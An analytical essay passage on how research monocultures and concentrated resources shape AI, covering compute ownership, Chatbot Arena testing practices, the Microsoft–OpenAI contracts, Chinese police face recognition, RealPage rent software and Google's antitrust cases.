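In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested whether eminent scientists keep others out of their fields. They compared the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

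This is unusually good evidence about what ends a monoculture, because early deaths are mostly unrelated to the state of a field. It suggests that a leader's presence had discouraged outsiders with valuable ideas. Few of these scientists were editing journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so most were probably not blocking rivals directly. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge them. But outsiders were less likely to enter where the dead scientist's collaborators still held influential positions, so control by a close-knit group seems to have mattered too.

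The findings may not carry over to AI. A life scientist's reputation can determine how others judge an ambiguous experiment, whereas AlexNet's ten-point lead was hard to ignore no matter who built it. A company's influence also doesn't end when its chief scientist dies.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is probably the best-known case in which critics blame a monoculture for slow progress. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis, that the disease starts when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Drugs that targeted amyloid failed in trial after trial. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT that researchers with other theories had struggled to get grants, publish in leading journals and attract investors, and that they blamed an influential group of amyloid supporters.

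Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis reply that it attracted so much effort because the genetic evidence for it is strong. Rare inherited mutations that affect amyloid-beta cause Alzheimer's at an early age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from, and they usually develop Alzheimer's-like brain changes by middle age. Defenders also say that the early drugs removed too little amyloid or that patients took them too late.

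Later trials gave the defenders some support. In a study of 1,795 people published in 2023, lecanemab, a drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Critics doubt that patients would notice this, and the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain.

The result makes it hard to call the amyloid hypothesis a simple mistake. It doesn't show that the field divided its money well, because a leading theory can deserve most of the funding and still get too much. Alzheimer's trials are expensive and take years, so supporters could reasonably blame each failure on the choice of drug or patients. AI researchers usually find out much sooner whether a method has stopped improving on a benchmark, but they may take just as long to realise that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

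### Monocultures without anyone in control

Some causes of a research monoculture do not require concentrated control. If a thousand equal funders replaced the few organisations that pay for most AI research, inventors would still lose much of the reward for early work on an alternative, and students would still learn the method they expected everyone else to use. A new method would still start years behind the established one on tuning, although large laboratories would no longer have such an advantage in paying for that work.

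More funders would make a bigger difference where a small group decides what others can do. A researcher rejected by one grant panel could apply to another with different members, an option that critics of the amyloid hypothesis say they lacked. A funder such as DARPA could no longer steer a whole field by changing the terms of its grants. Azoulay and colleagues' findings suggest that researchers would probably still be reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, because that reluctance does not depend only on who controls the money.

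Concentrated power can also help end a monoculture. A wealthy laboratory can move a hundred people to an unfashionable method and pay for years of poor results. Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that changes to conferences and funding are unnecessary because leading company laboratories already do this. They reply that those companies then decide which questions anyone explores, and may neglect questions whose answers benefit everyone but give no company an advantage. Research methods could therefore become more varied while fewer people decide which ones to try.

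## Whether the shared target concentrates resources or follows from them

A few companies own most of the computers used for AI, and several of the best-funded laboratories are trying to build AGI. Either fact could have caused the other. A goal as expensive and promising as AGI might draw money and chips to the few teams that seem able to reach it, which one could call the attraction hypothesis. On the steering hypothesis, companies that already had computers, data and customers favoured a goal that suited them, and the rest of the field followed their money. The hypotheses make different predictions:

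| | Attraction | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Laboratories adopt the goal while they are small | Companies are already rich when the field adopts their goal |
| Newcomers with the same goal | They raise money quickly | They raise money on the owners' terms |
| Newcomers with a different goal | They struggle because investors prefer AGI | They struggle unless their goal suits the owners |
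| Researchers given free compute | Most pursue the shared target anyway | Many turn to other goals |
| Everyone abandons the target | Concentration falls | Concentration stays about the same |

The early history mostly fits the view that the shared target attracted resources. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to solve intelligence, four years before Google bought the company. OpenAI adopted AGI as its goal while it was a nonprofit with wealthy donors but few computers, and Microsoft first invested in 2019. However, a company can steer a field without inventing its goal by choosing which small teams to fund.

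### Owners and users of compute

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. If the other three had equal shares and everyone else's were tiny, the Herfindahl index would be about 0.12, a level American merger authorities would call moderately concentrated.

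The leading laboratories use less of the world's AI compute than these five companies own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, biology, robotics and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

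Attraction alone can't explain these figures. Google and Meta would need enormous numbers of chips for advertising even if they stopped pursuing AGI, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest Meta used about half its AI compute for recommender systems.

The leading laboratories' share of the world's compute may grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of it now, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share after t years is 0.2 × (4/3)^t. That reaches 40% in about two and a half years and roughly 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and notes that such growth would eventually need an economic transformation to pay for it.

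OpenAI and Anthropic would still depend on their cloud partners, which own virtually all of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Suppliers also depend on a few customers. Epoch AI reports that four or five companies provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

### Where the money goes

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, shows how quickly a newcomer can attract resources. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year.

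In November 2026 Anthropic updated the financial filing for its planned stock market listing. It reported $16.96 billion in third-quarter revenue and $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to bring in $895 billion in revenue. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

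Much of the money that AGI attracts therefore passes through the laboratories to the owners of chips and data centres. Prior (2026) reports in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft would lose a great deal if OpenAI failed, so each company depends on the other.

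Revenue gives a rough idea of which models people use. By August 2026, OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because many are free to download and run. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2025.

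### Cheap training runs and expensive research

The attraction hypothesis usually relies on the premise that AGI needs enormous training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, casts doubt on part of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

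By a rough calculation, a run of 10²⁶ operations is small next to Anthropic's budget. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At 40% of that rate, the run would take about 35 million chip-hours. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could have finished the run in about a day and a half. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $90 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

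Many companies and governments could afford a $90 million training run, but they would find it much harder to pay for the experiments that show which run is worth doing, the failed runs, and the computers that serve millions of customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better algorithms matter more than bigger runs, the advantage goes to whoever can afford to search for them and keep them secret.

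Better algorithms can also help large laboratories more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The larger run starts with 100,000 times as much compute, and the technique raises its effective advantage to about 364,000 times, even if both laboratories read about it on the same day. Algorithms and compute are therefore not fully separate causes of progress.

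### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began as an academic project in 2023, offers a detailed view of how resources can affect a shared measure. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. If model A leads model B by d points, its expected chance of winning, leaving out ties, is

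1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, while a lead of 11 points means about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only one. In the three months before Meta released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions privately and Google tested 10. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

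Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company submits identical models whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best score out of 10 will be about 15 points too high, and the best out of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting two copies of the same model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

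The study also found large differences in access to data:

- Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from contests. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times as much as four leading academic and nonprofit laboratories combined.
- On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests. The figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.
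- The leaderboard had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than closed ones.

This data is useful because visitors repeat questions, and about 7% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the leaderboard. On a test made from leaderboard questions, the versions beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On a separate test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The leaderboard data improved the model's performance on leaderboard questions without making it more knowledgeable.

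LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any provider may test as many versions as it has capacity for, under a policy it published in March 2024. It also points out that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so it doesn't measure how human visitors would vote. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive.

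LMArena is right that the study's simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper also describes those gains inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena also replies that the difference between the identical copies was within normal statistical error, but this does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that error. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that letting companies choose among dozens of hidden scores encourages them to game the system.

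LMArena's figure for how often open models took part in contests is close to the study's. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and accuses the researchers of reporting 8.8%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the study's separate figure for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%.

Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena still promised clearer rules on testing and retiring models, and a "provisional" label for scores when a company had tested more than ten versions at once.

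LMArena's rules can create a feedback loop. The leaderboard shows the best models to visitors more often, to improve their experience. A high score therefore brings a company more questions and votes, which it can use to train a model that scores higher. But academics, not the large companies, created this measure, and the companies were then better placed to do well on it. The case is evidence of a limited kind of steering, in which resources help a company do well on a shared standard more than they help it set one.

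### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the target legal force. OpenAI said in a published description of its structure that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before then. Microsoft could therefore pay for years of research and have no rights to the most valuable result. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to insist on a demanding definition, such as the reported one based on $100 billion in profits.

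The companies rewrote these terms in October 2025:

- A panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with others.
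- OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services but could also buy compute elsewhere without offering Microsoft the business first.

The deal left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. Microsoft had used its position to weaken a clause that could have cut it off, as the steering hypothesis predicts. But OpenAI also gained, because it became less dependent on one supplier. In July 2026 the companies revised the deal again. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reports that Microsoft lost its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. The same month, Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026).

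Microsoft's choice of goal, once it was free to choose, is better evidence for attraction. In November 2025 it announced a team to pursue what it called "humanist superintelligence", and by June 2026 it was developing leading models to compete with OpenAI, as Sweezy (2026) describes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Microsoft had the money and computers to pursue almost any goal in AI, but it picked one close to OpenAI's after watching that much smaller company succeed with it.

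The contracts also show that control can move while the goal stays the same. OpenAI was still pursuing AGI in 2026, but it had more suppliers and a less powerful partner than in 2019.

### New laboratories with familiar backers

Some laboratories with aims other than AGI have raised a lot of money, which should be hard if AGI crowded out everything else. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. AMI Labs works instead on world models, programs that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, such as where a ball will roll if someone pushes it.

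LeCun has long wanted to build human-level AI, so AMI Labs adds more variety in methods than in goals. Its backers include Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of AMI's competitors use, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's investment firm.

Periodic Labs, which started in 2025 with $300 million, has the more distinct goal of discovering new materials, using AI and automated laboratories that test the AI's predictions. Nvidia and Bezos were among its investors too. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, shares the goal of surpassing human intelligence but plans to sell nothing until it gets there. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Nvidia had invested in it, as had Google's parent company, Alphabet, and that it was using Google's chips.

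Nvidia can profit from almost any goal that needs many chips, so it has little reason to insist on AGI. It has less reason to support research that would make large amounts of computing unnecessary. Its investments are therefore more likely to narrow the field's methods than the goals the field pursues. They also give one company a stake in laboratories that are supposed to be alternatives to one another, although a minority investor usually can't tell a laboratory what to study.

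These cases don't show that a good idea is enough to raise money. LeCun had won computing's most prestigious award, and the founders of the other two laboratories had held senior positions at OpenAI or Google. An unknown researcher with the same plans might have raised nothing.

Even rival developers of AGI rent data centres from each other. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another. A laboratory's independence can therefore depend on whether a competitor renews its lease.

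### Capture and public compute

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the messaging service Signal, made the best-known case that companies steer research in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that a few technology companies controlled the data and computing power behind deep learning's success, so universities depended on them for grants, equipment and jobs. This made it risky for academics to criticise the companies or ask questions they disliked. Whittaker compared this with the American military's influence over universities during the Cold War.

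The argument explains why companies gained influence after 2012 better than it explains the breakthrough itself. Academics assembled ImageNet, and a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two graphics cards. Google bought the team's start-up the following year, so a large company's resources came after the success. Capture is also difficult to rule out, because a company may weaken criticism either by funding its critics or by denying them money. The more varied topics of academic papers suggest that capture was at least incomplete in 2020.

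Whittaker also warned that a national research cloud would probably rent its equipment from the same companies and so extend their power. The United States later started a public computing programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million to the programme's pilot and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, although the pilot also used government supercomputers.

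In 2023 a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full programme. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 24 days. A programme of that size could support thousands of smaller projects, but it could not compete with a leading laboratory.

The pilot's first 35 projects included work on detecting faked videos, medical diagnosis and environmental protection, so researchers with public compute did not simply try to build smaller versions of ChatGPT. But they may have been studying these subjects already, and the pilot had asked for work on safe and trustworthy AI. To find out whether access changed researchers' goals, one could compare successful applicants with those narrowly rejected. If the two groups worked on similar topics beforehand but different ones two years later, the compute probably caused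 the change. If their topics were still similar, the compute had changed only who could do the work or how fast they could do it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have changed some of what people study. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and by 2020 a review by Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky covered more than 150 studies of how it worked. Researchers couldn't have looked inside it if Google had kept it secret. But they were all studying a model that one company had designed for its own reasons. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that open models still leave users dependent on large companies for computing power and software. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop is less dependent on them than someone who wants to train a large one.

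In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons where academics and companies would share leading models and large amounts of compute. Governments, philanthropists and industry would pay for it. He worries that a few private companies now decide who may work on the most advanced AI. One example is an Anthropic policy that let the company secretly worsen a model's answers if someone seemed to be using the model to train a competitor. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

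His model is the internet, whose inventors kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them. The comparison works well for software and research findings, which any number of people can copy without using them up. But if one team uses 10,000 chips for a month, nobody else can, so a commons for compute would need a committee to decide whose project goes first. That committee could favour variety or, as DARPA's advisers sometimes did, whatever was fashionable.

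Konwinski expects a commons with less money than the private laboratories to find approaches they have overlooked. He wants its researchers to "reach the frontier" without recreating those laboratories, but people who measure themselves against the frontier may end up with the same target as the companies. A commons that reserved half its compute for goals proposed by hospitals, schools or local governments would test more directly whether access can produce variety.

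### The strength of the loop

If both hypotheses are partly true, resources and the shared target could reinforce each other. Suppose each extra unit of resources held by the leading companies moves a units of the field's effort towards their target, and each unit of effort brings those companies b more units of resources. An initial gain of 10 units then grows to

10 / (1 − ab), as long as ab is less than 1.

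If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the total gain is 12.5, so the loop adds only a quarter to the original 10. If both are 0.9, the total is about 53. If either is zero, there is no loop and the total remains 10.

There is fairly good evidence that a popular approach brings resources to those already ahead. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after deep learning's sudden rise in 2012, large technology firms and elite universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while less prestigious universities lost ground. Few people had expected the breakthrough, so companies can't have planned it to exclude poorer universities. But deep learning is a method rather than a goal, and a field with many goals could have adopted it just as quickly. Anthropic's growth shows that the goal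 of AGI attracts money too, although some of that money goes to newcomers.

It is harder to show that resources change other people's goals. Companies' papers receive more citations, their chips and software make some methods easier, and their wealth helped them on Chatbot Arena. These advantages could affect how researchers work without changing what they want to achieve. Nobody has followed a large group of researchers to see whether they adopted AGI as a goal after receiving a company's money or compute.

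The loop therefore probably exists, but the evidence is stronger for methods and measures of success than for goals. It probably doesn't explain most of the concentration in chip ownership, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft had built huge data centres for other purposes before AGI became a commercial goal. A programme with more qualified applicants than chips could test whether access to compute influences researchers' goals by choosing recipients at random. If the winners of free compute from an AGI company moved towards AGI more often than the losers did, that would show such an influence. Repeating the lottery with publicly owned chips would show whether the source of the compute mattered or only the amount.

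## Who gained control from narrow AI systems

Governments and companies have used narrow AI systems long enough to show who gained control from them. Four questions help assess each system: who owns it, who can change it, whether the people it affects can refuse it, and whether it gave anyone power they did not already have. The last is the hardest to answer, because a police force or dominant company would be powerful without AI.

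### Face recognition in China

The most detailed evidence concerns China's police. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of records:

- News reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.
- Nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and face recognition companies.
- Software registrations from 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies.

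Local police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy face recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using local weather, which nobody controls. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, the weather in a particular place affects whether one happens there. They compared how strongly the weather affected unrest at those times in places whose police had already bought different amounts of face recognition.

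Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no clear difference to the weather's effect, and neither did cameras alone. Cameras and face recognition together cut the effect by more than half.

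These estimates are uncertain. The main result is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level after adjusting for population. The average area had 2.4 events a quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few places with a lot of unrest may have strongly influenced the results. In the version with cameras, better-equipped places had more unrest when the weather was average, perhaps because police buy equipment where unrest is growing. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

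Police agencies that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work. This fits the argument that narrow automation can reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

Police demand also influenced what companies built. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a restive area, it produced about ten (49%) more software products than it otherwise would have. Some were for commercial customers. Because the study covers only face recognition companies, it cannot show whether this demand drew researchers away from other kinds of AI.

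A 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports the distinction between cameras and face recognition. It mapped cameras using 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cameras did reduce protests within about 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved slightly further away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they protest, while face recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows. The city-level finding is a correlation, and cities with more face recognition may also have policed protests more harshly in other ways.

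Surveillance AI has spread to other governments. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The deals may not have caused the deterioration, because a government that is becoming more repressive may buy surveillance technology as part of that change. The data count deals but do not measure their size.

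Chinese law gives people a limited right to refuse facial recognition. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) require organisations that check someone's identity by face to offer a reasonable alternative. A resident who dislikes the face scanner at an apartment gate can ask for a key card. But this requirement covers checks that compare one face with one stored record. For equipment in public places, the rules require a public security purpose and a clear sign, but not an alternative for people who do not want to be identified.

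*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) reports that North Korean defectors in China could neither avoid public places nor control whether cameras matched their faces to existing records. One had started avoiding train stations, subway entrances and shopping centres, and moved back to the countryside. Defectors have unusually strong reasons to fear identification, but other groups may face similar pressure. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports that a university in Chongqing designed a system that uses sensors and cameras to detect strong emotion and warn police about petitioners, people who bring complaints against officials or others.

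Ownership of this technology is spread widely. More than 1,000 of the companies in the first study won public security contracts, so the police had many suppliers to choose from, while people on the street had no comparable choice.

### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 (*U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc.*), alleging that the software helped competing landlords coordinate. According to the department, landlords supplied confidential information about their flats, and RealPage used it to recommend rents to their competitors. The department also said that the software had features that limited price cuts, and that RealPage held meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

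An invented example shows why limiting price cuts would matter. Two landlords each own 100 flats. The number that a landlord lets at rent p, when the other charges r, is

120 − 0.1p + 0.05r.

Each landlord loses tenants by raising the rent but gains some when the other does so. If empty flats cost nothing, the possible outcomes are:

| | Monthly rent | Flats let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
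| Each landlord sets rent independently | $800 | 80 | $64,000 |
| Both follow a joint recommendation | $1,200 | 60 | $72,000 |
| One cuts its rent while the other stays at $1,200 | $900 | 90 | $81,000 |

Both landlords earn more at $1,200 than at $800, but each could earn more still by undercutting the other, so coordination tends to collapse unless something discourages the cuts. At $1,200, tenants pay more and 40 more flats stand empty.

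Real effects were much smaller. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that pricing algorithms added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat, and in 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at about $70. Landlords could also reject the software's recommendations, and some of its value came from responding faster to changes in demand, which can help tenants when landlords cut rents quickly in a slump.

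RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported, and a judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The federal case against RealPage therefore ended without a trial to test the allegations. The settlement changes what the software may do:

- With limited exceptions, it cannot use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent for a particular flat.
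- RealPage can train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least a year old and does not come from current leases.
- The models cannot estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned rents, and accept a monitor appointed by the court.

Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* adds that the terms last seven years but could end after four. The government has also pursued landlords. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports a judgment against one. The Justice Department (2026) proposed another judgment that would bar the landlord Willow Bridge from using other companies' confidential data in any pricing software of its own.

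Lawyers disagree about how much will change. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the Justice Department to explain how each term would stop RealPage from coordinating data and setting common pricing rules. Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could mostly continue "business as usual". A model may still learn from old data how tenants respond to a rent increase, but that data would be less useful for matching a competitor's rent this week.

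If the allegations were true, landlords gained the most power, while RealPage collected fees and more data. Thousands of separate owners could act a little more like a single owner because they used the same software. Tenants would have found it hard to avoid the software in a city where many large buildings used it, and most would not have known which buildings did.

### Google's search and advertising businesses

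Google built its lead in search and online advertising long before it had a chatbot. Separate programs ranked web pages, predicted which advertisements people would click and ran auctions for advertising space. Some used machine learning, but each did a fairly specific job.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google had paid companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default, spending $26.3 billion in 2021. The defaults brought Google more searches, and it used records of what people clicked to improve its results. Mehta found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years.

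Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, Mulholland (2026), counters in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to, and says Apple and Mozilla testified that it gave their customers the best results. Mehta also accepted that Google had built a better search engine. Google's product quality, data and contracts reinforced one another, so the case doesn't show how much power Google would have gained from its algorithms alone.

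The remedies are meant to weaken that loop. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays*, explains that default contracts can now last only one year and that Google must share its web index and some user data with qualified competitors. The terms run for six years. The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for defaults, and according to Digiday, it also rejected a general ban on Google favouring its own services.

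Both sides have appealed. MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling, ask for harsher* (2026) reports that the government wants the lower court to consider tougher remedies. The appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had also monopolised both the market for software that websites use to manage their advertising space and the market for exchanges where advertisers bid for it. She found no monopoly in the tools that advertisers use, as ABA Journal reported.

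Google ran both the auctioneer and one of the bidders. Under a policy nicknamed Last Look, its exchange could see the best rival bid before making its own. Suppose a rival offered $4 for a thousand advertisements, and an advertiser on Google's exchange was willing to pay up to $6. In a sealed auction, that advertiser might have bid $5. With Last Look, Google's exchange could win at $4.01, and the website showing the advertisements would earn 99 cents less. Predicting an advertisement's value requires some machine learning, but this advantage came from Google being on both sides of the sale.

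In September 2026 Brinkema rejected the government's request to break up this business. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, describes the rules she imposed instead. Google's software for websites must work as well with other exchanges as with Google's own, and its most popular buying tool cannot favour Google's exchange unless doing so serves the advertiser's goals. These rules also last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted. The head of PubMatic, a competitor, expects them to open the market for the first time in about 15 years. Montoya is more sceptical because the judge rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. The government may still appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

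Both judges cited newer AI as a possible source of competition when they rejected break-ups. If they were right, general-purpose models could reduce the control a company gained with narrower systems. Montoya thinks events in search so far suggest the opposite. Google can put its own models into a search engine that people already use, so general AI could also strengthen its position.

### Weather and protein prediction

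Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google DeepMind, whose weather and protein models have given it much less power over their users.

In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, a global weather model trained on about four decades of records assembled by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body. DeepMind released the code and the trained model, so other organisations could run and change it. In December 2025 the US weather agency began using a global model that it had made by retraining GraphCast on its own data, and Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, cannot switch that model off.

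The National Hurricane Center, part of the same agency, began using forecasts from a newer DeepMind model in 2025. Google ran this model itself. Forecasters at the center compare its forecasts with those from American and European agencies' models, then write the official forecast. Local officials decide whether to order an evacuation.

Using several models limits how much the center depends on any one supplier. If n forecasts have errors with standard deviation s, and every pair of errors has correlation c, the error of their average has standard deviation

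s × √(c + (1 − c)/n).

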